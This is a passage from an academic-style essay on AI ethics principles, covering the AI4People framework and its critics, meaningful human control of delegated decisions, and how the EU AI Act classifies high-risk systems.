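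Unequal knowledge alone doesn't show that the four principles are insufficient, because patients seldom understand a treatment as well as their doctor does. The argument seems to need the further premise that in medicine a professional normally understands the treatment reasonably well and has a duty to answer for it, while an AI system may have nobody in that position. On this reading, explicability requires the understanding and accountability that could be assumed in medical ethics.

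The fifth principle is meant to make the other four workable:

- To tell whether a system is beneficent or harmful, people have to understand what it actually does to society.
- To decide whether to delegate a choice, they have to know how the system would act in their place.
- To treat people justly after a bad outcome, they have to know whom to hold accountable, which requires some idea of why it happened.

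A medical model that Rich Caruana and colleagues re-examined in 2015 illustrates the first of these. It predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it had learned that asthma *lowered* the risk. Asthma patients in the training data died less often, but only because hospitals had given them intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home might have sent away people who badly needed hospital care. A doctor who saw only the predictions might miss this mistake, which would be obvious from the rule itself.

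The two questions in explicability resemble the two demands of tracing, but tracing requires one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility. Floridi and colleagues require only that both questions have answers. An engineer could answer the first, and a manager who knows nothing about the system could answer the second. A system can therefore be explicable in Floridi and colleagues' sense without being under meaningful human control.

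### The 20 recommendations

The paper ends with 20 recommendations, sorted by verb: three things to *assess*, eight to *develop*, six to *incentivise* and three to *support*.

The first group covers assessments of whether courts can deal with harm that AI causes, which tasks people should not delegate to AI, and whether existing law has a good enough ethical basis to keep up with the technology. The incentives are mostly EU funding for research, public consultation and special zones with lighter regulation where companies can test AI systems. The support measures are codes of conduct for people who work with data and AI, help for company boards in taking responsibility for the ethics of their products, and education.

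The recommendations to develop new institutions are more concrete, and several show how to put explicability into practice. One calls for a framework for systems that make "socially significant decisions". Individuals could get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how such a system reached a decision, especially if the consequences were unwelcome, and the details would differ by industry. Another would let courts examine algorithmic decisions. Where disclosure would endanger national security, Floridi and colleagues suggest techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim about a system without revealing how it works.

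Floridi et al. (2018) also recommend audits that look for unwanted consequences such as unfair bias, and a fund or similar scheme, perhaps with insurers, to share the cost of severe risks. People who suffer harm should have an accessible way to seek redress, which might include an AI ombudsperson, a guided complaints process and compulsory liability insurance for some kinds of product. The paper also proposes a new EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products scientifically, much as the European Medicines Agency does for drugs, alongside a system for monitoring products after release, in which some companies would have to report problems.

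Together these measures would help considerably in finding harm and compensating for it, but they would do less to close a responsibility gap. The redress scheme requires a clear allocation of accountability "to humans and/or organisations", so a company could satisfy it by compensating the victim through its insurer, even if no individual had understood the system. There might still be nobody who deserved the blame.

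### From AI4People to the European guidelines

Floridi and Cowls presented the same five principles again in 2019 as a framework for writing laws, technical standards and rules for particular sectors. They worried that a growing number of rival lists would create a "market for principles", in which organisations could choose the ones they liked best.

By then the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had published its own guidelines. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) records that the group presented them on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a December 2018 draft. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019) quotes the guidelines' four principles, which are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence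 is no longer a principle, though the guidelines include well-being elsewhere.

The expert group also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. According to Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI*, they are:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
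6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

This list splits explicability into transparency and accountability. Unlike the 2018 paper, it also makes human oversight a separate requirement, which brings it closer to the demand for human control. SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises this requirement as saying that systems should support human agency and basic rights, and should not "decrease, limit or misguide human autonomy". That wording is still much too broad for a hospital or a police force to judge whether its supervision is good enough.

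Floridi and Cowls write that the expert group "largely adopted" their framework. They add that the group's guidelines influenced the principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and that those principles reached 42 countries. The framework was influential, but that is weak evidence that its principles are correct, because Floridi chaired AI4People and was also a member of the expert group.

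### Principles without a profession

Medicine made its four principles effective through institutions that AI developers mostly lack. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes four differences between the two fields:

- **Aims.** Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a legal duty to her. Private developers have their main duties to shareholders, and nobody has the patient's special claim on them.
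- **History.** Medicine has revised its standards over centuries, sometimes after terrible abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for instance, followed Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared account of good practice.
- **Methods.** Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents turn medical principles into everyday rules. Developers have few proven ways to do this, and each step from a principle to a technical requirement involves a fresh moral choice.
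- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose her licence. A software engineer usually doesn't need one, so expulsion from a professional body won't stop her working.

There is some evidence that the last difference matters. Mittelstadt cites an experiment in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis covering other occupations found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. Mittelstadt therefore recommends, among other things, licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police.

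Floridi and colleagues can reply that they proposed more than principles. Their oversight agency, audits and compulsory insurance are the kind of mechanisms that Mittelstadt finds missing. The criticism applies more to their recommendation for the professions, which relies on self-regulatory codes and on "trust-labels" that are supposed to make customers demand ethical products.

Another reply is that auditors can test systems against declared principles. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that companies use their principles as a "North Star" for internal audits before a system is released. This makes a vague promise more useful, although a company that audits itself can still ignore the result. Defenders also argue that principles can change professional culture. Doctors once assumed that they knew best, and the principle of autonomy helped to change that, even before anyone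 turned it into detailed rules. Mittelstadt's evidence is compatible with this reply, but it suggests that cultural change needs enforcement too.

### When the principles conflict

The 2018 paper doesn't rank its five principles or give a procedure for resolving conflicts between them, which are common. For example, reducing bias may require larger and more varied datasets, which is hard to combine with giving people more control over their personal data. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) give this example in a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, and they found it unclear across the guidelines which principles should take priority.

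The AI principles share this difficulty with bioethics. Doctors and ethics committees balance the four principles case by case, and some bioethicists give autonomy some priority. Mittelstadt thinks we should expect serious disagreement, and even welcome it, as a sign that people are taking the ethics seriously. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reports that the European expert group wrote more about reconciling competing requirements in its final guidelines than in the draft.

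However, the five principles are unranked, which is a serious limitation for the question of human control. The rule that people may use a high-risk system *only if* they keep meaningful control over it implies that no benefit can make up for a lack of control. The principles can't establish that by themselves. Someone could accept all five and still conclude that a machine nobody can supervise saves enough lives to justify its use.

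### Whether explicability belongs on the list

Some medical ethicists think the original four principles already cover explicability. A doctor who must avoid harm has to understand her tools, a patient can't give informed consent without an explanation, and justice requires that people be able to challenge decisions about their care. Floridi and colleagues seem to concede part of this when they say explicability serves the other principles. A defender of the fifth principle can answer that a principle doesn't have to be an ultimate goal. It can also connect general moral theories with practical rules, and under most moral theories it would be reckless to rely on a tool one can't understand when lives are at stake.

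The dispute has a practical consequence. If explanations matter only as a means to other goals, people can do without them whenever they can reach those goals another way, such as by thorough testing.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, goes further, arguing that the principle applies to the wrong thing. We ask for explanations of particular decisions because of the harm they may do, whoever or whatever makes them. Robbins would demand an explanation from a daughter who hit her brother but not from one who suddenly started to dance, and it would be odd to require that all children be "explicable". Likewise, nobody needs a program to justify its moves in the board game Go.

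A more serious example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it identified cardiac arrests with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. If the law required every AI system to explain its decisions, emergency services would have to give up this software. Robbins claims that the software can't cause harm, because if it misses a case the patient is no worse off than without it. But he admits in a footnote that operators may stop looking for cardiac arrests that the software hasn't flagged. Because of this automation bias, even a system that only gives advice can do harm.

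Floridi and colleagues have a partial answer to the main objection, because their recommendation on explanations covers only systems that make socially significant decisions. Robbins sees such qualifications as an admission that the demand for explanations really concerns decisions. The two sides are fairly close on that point, but Floridi and colleagues state their general principle without this limit.

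Robbins also finds a catch in the principle, using the example of a program that decides on loans:

1. An explanation is useful only if a person can tell whether the reasons in it are acceptable.
2. If people already know which reasons are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program as fixed rules.
3. So wherever an explanation would be useful, there is no need for machine learning.

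The second step is doubtful. A loan officer can recognise that skin colour is an unacceptable reason without being able to list every acceptable one or say how much weight each should have. Machine learning might find the weights while she rules out the bad reasons. Robbins grants that explanations could also reveal good reasons nobody had thought of, but argues that people could then write those into fixed rules too.

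Robbins takes the main purpose of explicability to be meaningful human control, meaning that a person who knows the reasons for a decision can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. An explanation meant to give control should go to the person using the system. For example, a heat map of a brain scan may help a doctor check a diagnosis even if it means nothing to the patient. Floridi and colleagues had a wider audience in mind, including "the proverbial person 'on the street'". The connection with meaningful human control is Robbins's interpretation, which is reasonable, but an explanation gives control only to someone who also has the time and authority to act on it.

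Philosophers have not settled the reasons for requiring explanations from AI, which Buijsman (2026) revisits in *Accuracy is not all you need!*.

### How much agreement there was

Floridi and colleagues found the overlap between the six documents "impressive and reassuring". How reassuring the overlap is depends on how they chose the documents and matched the principles, and the matching took some interpretation. For example, they say all six documents refer to explicability in some form, but they quote terms from only five, leaving out the Montreal Declaration.

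Jobin and colleagues reviewed a much larger sample of 84 documents. They sorted the contents into eleven principles and found none that appeared in all 84. The table matches the five principles of 2018 with the nearest of these eleven.

| Principle of 2018 | Nearest category in the review | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Beneficence | 41 |
| Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence | 60 |
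| Autonomy | Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Justice | Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Explicability (intelligibility) | Transparency | 73 |
| Explicability (accountability) | Responsibility | 60 |

The figures support the decision to add explicability, since transparency is the most common theme. They give less support to the idea that everyone agrees on the five principles. Fewer than half of the documents mention beneficence, and only about 40% mention freedom or autonomy, the principle closest to human control. Documents also use the same word for different demands. Some calls for transparency are for developers to publish their source code, while others are for them to disclose how they use data.

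The larger review has its own weaknesses. Counting how many documents mention a principle doesn't show how much weight they give it. The sample leans towards English, and none of its documents come from an African or South American country. The review is also not fully independent, because its sample includes the AI4People paper and Effy Vayena co-wrote both. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge a similar bias in their own six documents, which all came from Western democracies or international initiatives, and say that the framework would benefit from other perspectives.

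Even if all parties agreed on the principles, the principles could still be wrong, or the parties could understand them differently. Mittelstadt warns that words like "fairness" and "dignity" can hide deep political disagreement, which appears only when somebody tries to apply them.

### Turning principles into methods

Floridi soon accepted part of this criticism. *From What to How* (2019), which he wrote with Jessica Morley and two others, describes the emerging consensus as fragile because the lists have gaps and use different terms. It also calls the gap between principles and practice large. It still argues that a common framework is worth having, because without one different groups would find it harder to design AI together.

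Later work has continued in this direction, including in defence, which AI4People's selection criteria had excluded. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes a method for applying ethical principles to military AI. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Floridi had argued in 2018 that states should regulate AI to prevent a cyber arms race.

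## Choosing what to delegate: the autonomy principle and human control compared

Autonomy is the closest of the five principles to a demand for human control, so anyone who cites Floridi and colleagues in support of such control has to rely mainly on it. Their short section on the principle is titled "Autonomy: The Power to Decide (Whether to Decide)".

In medicine, a patient usually loses the power to decide against her will, for instance because illness has left her unable to judge her own interests. People who adopt AI give up some of that power willingly. Floridi and colleagues therefore look for a balance between the decisions people keep and the ones they hand to machines. They call their answer "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model, and it has three parts:

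1. People always keep the power to decide which decisions to take.
2. They may cede a decision where overriding reasons, such as efficacy, outweigh the loss of control over it.
3. Any delegation remains "overridable in principle", so that people can decide to decide again.

Floridi et al. (2018) give the example of a pilot who can turn off the autopilot and regain full control of the aircraft. She lets the autopilot fly because it can hold a course for hours without tiring, and she can change her mind.

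All three parts are underspecified. Floridi and colleagues want to protect human choice "at least for significant decisions", but they don't define significance. Efficacy is their only example of an overriding reason, and they don't say how much better than a person a machine has to be. "Overridable" could mean that people can stop an action in progress, undo it afterwards, or stop delegating such decisions in future. A pilot who switches off the autopilot both interrupts its current action and ends the delegation, so the example doesn't settle which ability matters.

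### What the paper says about control

The 2018 paper never uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but the heading of its passage on what AI can help societies achieve includes the words "Without Reducing Human Control". In that passage, Floridi and colleagues make their clearest statement about supervision, warning that people may delegate important tasks, and above all decisions, that "should remain at least partly subject to human supervision and choice".

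This implies that there are decisions people shouldn't hand over completely. The paper doesn't identify them, but it recommends doing so through "participatory mechanisms", meaning a continuing public debate that includes government, industry and civil society. The words "at least partly" also set a low minimum, since an operator who glances at a screen once an hour is still partly supervising the system.

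The autonomy principle allows people to give up some control for the sake of efficacy, but it uses "control" in a different sense from the demand for meaningful human control. For Floridi and colleagues, a person who delegates a decision loses some control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that she can delegate the decision and still have control, provided that the system responds to the relevant reasons (tracking) and its outcomes can be traced to someone who understands the system and their own responsibility (tracing). The two positions therefore conflict only if people give up tracking or tracing for efficacy, and the 2018 paper doesn't discuss whether they may.

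### Two sources that go further

One of the paper's six source documents, the March 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, does use the phrase "meaningful human control." The group explains it as the idea that people must have the last word over computers and algorithms, and are therefore morally responsible for the results. The group's list of principles doesn't use the phrase, but it includes the idea. Under autonomy, the group writes that human freedom translates into "human responsibility and thus control over and knowledge about" autonomous systems.

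Floridi and colleagues quote only the end of this sentence, which says that such systems must not impair people's freedom to set their own standards and live by them. They omit the words about control and knowledge immediately before it, perhaps because the committee was looking for what six documents had in common and dealt with knowledge under explicability. Still, the European Group made control a part of autonomy, whereas the 2018 summary includes only a power to choose and to reverse the choice.

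The two texts nearly agree on delegation. The European Group also wants people to choose "whether, when and how" to delegate. It adds that systems must be transparent and predictable, because otherwise users could not intervene or shut them down when they thought this morally required. This is stronger than requiring that systems can be overridden in principle, because users must also be able to tell when to override them.

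The last of the House of Lords committee's five principles, as listed in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee*, is that AI should never have "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". Floridi and colleagues call this a narrower stance than the European one, and it does cover less. But within its subject it is much stricter than decide-to-delegate, because "never" allows no exception for overriding reasons. A commander who delegates the choice of targets to a machine because it is more accurate than her staff, and who can switch it off whenever she likes, follows the decide-to-delegate model but breaks the Lords' rule. Floridi and colleagues understate this difference when they write that the source documents "express a similar sentiment in slightly different ways".

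The Lords' rule is hard to apply as it stands. If "autonomous power" means any power to act without approval, the rule forbids a self-driving car to brake hard enough to bruise its passengers, even to save a pedestrian. If it means the power to choose harm as a goal, hardly any existing system has it. A reasonable interpretation lies somewhere between these, and must specify how much human control makes a power no longer autonomous. Applying the rule therefore requires an account of meaningful control.

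In *A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics*, Formosa, Wilson and Richards (2021) adapt the five 2018 principles into a more specific version for cybersecurity. Human control isn't a separate principle in their framework, so a requirement for it would have to follow from autonomy or one of the other four. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) set out a control requirement for automated cyber defence, but they model it on the regulation of self-driving vehicles. A security team that wants to cite the 2018 paper for such a requirement has to work out for itself how the requirement follows from the principles.

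### Where the two ideas come apart

A system can satisfy decide-to-delegate without being under meaningful human control. One image classifier was meant to detect wolves but learned to detect snow. Suppose a sheep farmer lets it close a gate whenever it registers a wolf. Wolves come to her farm only when it snows, so the gate works well for years. She chose to delegate the decision, she had a good reason, and she can switch the system off. But the gate would also close for a husky in the snow and stay open for a wolf when there was no snow. The system therefore fails the tracking condition, although the farmer couldn't tell this from its good record.

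Autonomy is arguably meant to work alongside the 2018 paper's other four principles. One of these, explicability, requires people to know how a system would act before they delegate to it, and the farmer lacked that knowledge. The five principles together would therefore catch more bad cases than autonomy alone, but they would still miss some. If the farmer found out about the snow and kept the gate anyway, her choice would be informed, but the gate would still respond to the wrong thing.

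The opposite case, control without an override, is harder to establish. Nobody can stop an airbag once it has begun to inflate. Yet a well-designed airbag responds to the relevant fact, a serious collision, and to the reason cars have airbags, which is to protect the people inside. Its engineers can understand what it does and know that others may blame them if it fails. It can therefore satisfy both tracking and tracing.

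The airbag violates the autonomy principle if "overridable" means that people must be able to stop each action. It may not if they only need to be able to withdraw the delegation, because in many cars the driver can switch off the passenger airbag before fitting a child seat. The words "in principle" favour this second interpretation. The airbag is therefore only weak evidence that meaningful human control can exist where decide-to-delegate fails.

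Floridi and colleagues also warn that if people lose their skills in fields such as aviation and medical diagnosis, an AI malfunction could become dangerous. A pilot who has forgotten how to fly by hand can in principle override the delegation by turning off the autopilot, but she would be unwise to do so. The table applies both ideas to these cases.

| Case | Can people take the decision back? | Tracking | Tracing |
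|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot with a skilled pilot | Yes, at any time | Yes, if the pilot takes over when the autopilot can't cope | Yes, if the pilot understands the system and her duty |
| Autopilot with a pilot who has lost her skills | In principle only | No, if conditions arise that the autopilot can't handle | Possibly, to a manager who neglected her training |
| Gate that closes when it detects snow | Yes, at any time | No | Possibly, to a developer who could have found the flaw |
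| Well-designed airbag | Only before a crash | Yes | Yes, to its engineers |

The decide-to-delegate principle governs handing a decision over to an AI system and being able to take it back. Tracking concerns how the system behaves while the decision is delegated, which is when most of the harm would happen.

### Overriding at machine speed

The phrase "in principle" may mean very little when a machine acts faster than a person can think, as the C-RAM gun does when it fires at incoming rockets. Kozlovski argues more generally that involving a person guarantees nothing if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. In civilian energy networks, even seconds of disruption can cause power cuts and safety hazards, according to Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, so operators also have a strong reason to let software respond first.

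Kang and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with a measurement. They define an intervention probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ | s, t]

Here *s* is the system's state, for example only giving advice or acting by itself, *t* is the time, and τ is the period within which an override still counts. An organisation estimates the probability from records of how quickly staff respond to alerts, tests of the override channels, and evidence that somebody qualified was on call. If staff succeed in 19 out of 20 realistic drills, the estimate is about 95%. It may be much lower at three in the morning with one tired analyst on duty. Kang and colleagues add that a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can both understand the action and override it in time.

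This is a clear improvement on "in principle", because an auditor can check it. But a high probability means only that somebody could have intervened in time, and she might still have made the wrong choice. The organisation also sets τ itself, and could choose a period that ends after the damage is done. Kang and colleagues tested their framework on two invented scenarios, so nobody yet knows what figures teams in working security centres would achieve.

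They also separate actions that staff can reverse from those with a high impact. Software that isolates a computer from the network may act first if people have rehearsed how to reconnect the computer within a set time. The 2018 wording is adequate for such actions, even at machine speed, because a person can still reverse them afterwards. It is much less useful for irreversible actions.

### Who delegates, and who bears the result

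Under the autonomy principle, "humans" should keep the power to decide, but the principle does not specify which humans. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, points out that the word could mean users, operators, citizens, or everybody, and that each answer leads to radically different demands on design and governance. A stop button in the control room may be enough if the word means operators, but if it means everyone affected, a bank would need each applicant's agreement before letting software decide on loans.

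Delegating a decision to an AI system can put people at risk who had no say in the choice. This problem is smaller in medicine, because the patient who consents to a treatment is also the one who undergoes it. The autopilot example makes the problem easy to miss because the pilot is on board and shares the danger, but her passengers had no say in when she switched the autopilot on. With a weapon or a credit-scoring program, the person who delegates may bear none of the risk.

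Floridi et al. (2018) acknowledge that the capacity to decide, and to decide again, is not "distributed equally across society", and leave this problem to the principle of justice. The account of meaningful human control is no better on this point, because tracing requires a suitable person among those who design or use a system, and neither tracking nor tracing requires the consent of the people the system affects.

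For systems that can do grave harm, the most defensible reading of "humans" is citizens acting through public institutions. This fits the paper's recommendation of a public debate on what not to delegate, and the European Group likewise wants democratic debate to settle the key decisions on regulating AI. However, citizens who can change future law still cannot stop a system that is already acting on them, so someone closer to the machine must be able to stop it.

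### Personal autonomy and control over machines

A deeper objection is that personal autonomy and control over a machine are separate, so a principle that protects one may do little for the other. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides personal autonomy into authenticity and agency. A person has authenticity if her beliefs and values are her own and don't result from manipulation. She has agency if she can act on them and has meaningful options. Prunkl argues that guidelines on AI mix up authenticity and agency, even though the two call for different measures, such as protecting people from manipulation online and giving the passenger of a driverless car authority over its functions.

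Delegation needn't reduce either kind of autonomy. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose what he wants. She doesn't control what he buys, but nobody forced her to ask him, and she has hardly given up her autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, agree that deciding to delegate can be an autonomous act if the decision is deliberate and free from coercion and manipulation. They endorse meta-autonomy if mechanisms for consent and transparency are in place.

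The reverse is possible as well. An operator may have excellent control over a machine while following orders she has never thought about, or acting on beliefs that somebody planted in her. So neither autonomy nor control guarantees the other, and an argument from the autonomy principle to a control requirement needs an extra premise. It might run like this:

1. People ought to keep their autonomy.
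2. If nobody has meaningful control over a system, the system reduces people's autonomy.
3. So people ought to keep meaningful control over such systems.

The second premise is false as a general claim. A poorly understood program that recommends songs may be outside anyone's meaningful control and still leave its users as free as before. The premise is more plausible for systems that can take away options that matter. Laitinen and Sahlgren cite the philosopher Charles Taylor's contrast between restrictions on religious freedom and having to stop at a red light. Both interfere with what people do, but only the restrictions on religion seriously threaten autonomy. A system that can wrongly imprison someone or cut off her medical care also seriously threatens autonomy.

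Even there, the argument applies to machines under human control as well as uncontrolled ones. A missile ends all its victim's choices whether a person or a program selected the target. To show that the program is worse, one has to add that it will make more mistakes, that nobody will answer for them, or, as the European Group believes, that human dignity requires human involvement. Autonomy supports the demand for control mainly when combined with one of these claims.

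### In defence of the 2018 wording

Decide-to-delegate is also loose for a reason: Floridi and colleagues were writing principles for all AI, including low-risk systems. They deny that people lose as much agency as they delegate. A good system can let people do more, and Laitinen and Sahlgren likewise observe that delegation can free time for more meaningful tasks. A rule that required a person to approve or be able to halt every action would rule out airbags and slow many systems that work better without interruption.

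People sometimes have good reason to limit their own power to intervene. Floridi and colleagues give the example of setting an alarm clock, which uses an earlier choice to guide later behaviour, and they think such self-imposed nudges preserve autonomy. The same reasoning explains why pilots defer by default to collision-avoidance systems. Under a strict duty to keep every decision open at all times, the most frightened person would make the final decision. Requiring control only "in principle" lets people decide calmly, in advance, when a machine should act without them.

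This is a good defence of the wording as a general principle. It works best where people can notice and correct mistakes before they cause much harm, as a listener can with a bad playlist or a network team with a wrongly isolated computer. It works much less well where the first mistake may kill somebody, because withdrawing the delegation afterwards protects only people who would be at risk later.

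## Which systems are high-risk, and what "prerequisite" means

The demand for meaningful human control applies only to high-risk systems. Identifying them takes some judgement, because the features that make a decision risky don't always occur together.

### Five features of a high-risk decision

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it reaches, whether it affects basic rights such as liberty, and how uncertain people are about what the system will do.

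The table applies them to four systems. A dosing program sets the amount of a blood-thinning drug for each hospital patient. A parole score predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, and a parole board uses it to decide on release. A grid controller balances electricity supply and demand and can disconnect whole districts. The last is an ordinary spam filter.

| Feature | Drug dose | Parole score | Grid controller | Spam filter |
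|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A wrong dose can kill | A prisoner may lose years of liberty, or a dangerous one may go free | A power cut can kill people who rely on medical equipment | Somebody misses a message |
| Irreversibility | High | High, since nobody can give back the years | Power returns, but the dead don't | Low, if the message is in a folder |
| People affected by one error | One | One prisoner and any victims | Thousands or more | Usually one |
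| Basic rights | Life and bodily integrity | Liberty and equal treatment | Life, indirectly | Rarely any |
| Uncertainty | Highest for unusual patients | High, and hard to reduce | Highest in rare faults | High, because spammers adapt |

The spam filter shows that neither uncertainty nor scale alone makes a system high-risk. One flaw in a popular filter could misfile mail for millions of people without much harm to any of them. The dosing program and the parole score are used on one person at a time, but that person may lose her life or her freedom. Severity therefore matters most, and the other features make a severe harm worse or harder to prevent.

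Uncertainty about the parole score is especially hard to reduce. If the board keeps a prisoner in prison because of a bad score, nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime if released, so the board can't fully check the predictions it acts on.

The same software can also be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so people have to consider how a system is used when they classify its risk. A spam filter, for example, could do grave harm if a hospital let it silently delete urgent test results, or if a government used it to block messages from the opposition.

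The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk, contains a longer list of features. *Article 7*, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to the Act's high-risk list. The criteria include how intense the harm is, how many people it affects and whether the outcome is easy to reverse. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. The Commission must also consider whether people can opt out and whether they are in a weak position compared with whoever uses the system. For example, a prisoner can't switch to another parole board the way an email user can switch providers.

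The Commission must consider whether a person can override the system and how large its benefits are, but these two legal criteria would cause problems in an ethical definition. If ethicists used them, a system under good human control might no longer count as high-risk, and the requirement for control would then no longer apply to it. A very beneficial system might also be exempt, even if nobody controlled it. It is clearer to judge risk by what could happen if the system failed or somebody misused it, and to consider control and benefits separately.

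### Safety-critical systems

Engineers call a system *safety-critical* if its failure could kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. The dosing program and the grid controller fit this description. The parole score fits it poorly, because its most typical harm is an unjust stay in prison, which can happen even when the system works exactly as specified, if the specification is unfair. By contrast, the sprinkler controller in an unstaffed warehouse may be safety-critical because of the goods inside, even if its failure would threaten nobody's life or rights.

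*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) redefined a related term in EU law, "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software intended only for convenience or better performance has no safety function. The failure criterion matters for the grid controller because an operator might buy it only to cut costs, but its failure could still endanger people.

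### The prerequisite claim and its weaker relatives

The claim that many ethicists make is this: *if a system is high-risk, its use is permissible only if it is under meaningful human control.* With H for "high-risk", P for "its use is permissible" and C for "under meaningful human control", it has the form

H → (P → C)

The claim prohibits only the use of high-risk systems without meaningful control. It doesn't apply to low-risk systems, and it doesn't require a person to approve each action, because tracking and tracing don't require that.

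Three weaker claims are easy to mistake for it:

- Control is one good among others, and people should weigh it against benefits such as lives saved.
- Control is the default, but people may give it up if a system performs sufficiently better without it.
- Only some high-risk decisions require control, such as decisions to imprison or kill.

Suppose a hospital has a dosing program that causes half as many fatal overdoses as its doctors. The company that built the program has closed, and nobody is now in a position to understand its limits, so tracing fails. If control is one good among others, the hospital should probably use the program. If control is the default, the hospital first needs strong evidence, which good trials could provide. If only some decisions require control, the answer depends on whether dosing is one of them.

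Under the prerequisite claim, the hospital can't use the program until somebody restores control over it, even though patients may die in the meantime. Anyone who defends the claim needs an argument that justifies this risk. The main candidates are that somebody must be answerable for serious harm, and that control prevents disasters that trials don't reveal.

Asking someone whether any level of performance would persuade her to give up control shows which claim she holds. If she names a level, however high, she treats control as a default.

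Even if control is a prerequisite for an acceptable high-risk system, it isn't enough to make one acceptable. A parole board might understand its score thoroughly, know that it penalises prisoners for their race, and use it for that reason. The board would be in control and acting wrongly, like the commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. EU law doesn't treat supervision as sufficient either. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans nine practices outright, including social scoring, which would remain unlawful even with a human supervisor.

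Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, argues that whenever designers treat AI as a teammate, people must keep the leading role and "ultimate authority" over it. This requirement covers far more than high-risk systems, including an assistant that helps someone plan a holiday. It may also be weaker than the prerequisite claim, because a person can have ultimate authority over a machine without understanding what it will do.

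### The 2018 recommendation on tasks people should keep

In their second recommendation, Floridi et al. (2018) call for a public assessment of which tasks people should not delegate to AI. They want it to take existing law into account, and they link it to a later recommendation on public consultation, where they suggest opinion polls, focus groups and experiments that present people with simulated ethical dilemmas.

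The recommendation fits best with the claim that only some decisions require control. It assumes that tasks differ, and an inquiry would determine which ones people should keep. That list might include every high-risk task, which would be at least as demanding as the prerequisite claim. But it might also exclude drug doses, because patients prefer whichever method makes fewer mistakes.

For tasks on the list, the recommendation is stricter than the prerequisite claim, because it forbids delegating them to a machine even under meaningful human control. If a society decides that AI must not make parole decisions, for example, even a well-controlled parole machine is unacceptable. For all other tasks, the autonomy principle allows people to give up control for overriding reasons such as efficacy, which makes control look like a default. The 2018 paper therefore comes closer to two weaker claims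 combined than to the prerequisite claim.

Floridi and colleagues call automated decisions about parole and creditworthiness "commonplace but still significant uses". These examples come from a discussion of the danger that people stop taking responsibility for systems they regard as beyond human understanding. Both uses are obvious candidates for the assessment, but the paper doesn't say what the result should be.

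Consultation can show what people are willing to accept, and those who will live with a system have a good claim to be heard. But consultation cannot settle the prerequisite claim, which is about what is permissible, because majorities have accepted unjust rules before.

### How the AI Act classifies systems

High-risk is a legal category in the AI Act, and a system can fall into it in two ways. The first, described in the European Commission's *Article 6*, is through product law. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and certain EU laws cover that product and require it to pass an assessment by an outside body. The dosing program would qualify this way if medical device law required such an assessment for it.

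The second route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this list covers specific uses in eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and training
4. employment
5. essential public and private services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
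8. justice and democratic processes

The grid controller belongs under critical infrastructure if it is a safety component in the electricity supply. The parole score most likely belongs under law enforcement, which includes systems that assess the risk of reoffending. But the Act bans predicting crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. An ordinary spam filter isn't on the list.

A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts prisoners' files by date might qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, such as a score that profiles prisoners.

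A company can't avoid the high-risk category by promising that a person will make the final decision. The European Commission argues in its draft that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and so doesn't affect whether that purpose is on the list. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor. Once a system is high-risk, human oversight is "a prerequisite for compliance". If oversight could take a system out of the category, adding it would remove the requirement to have it.

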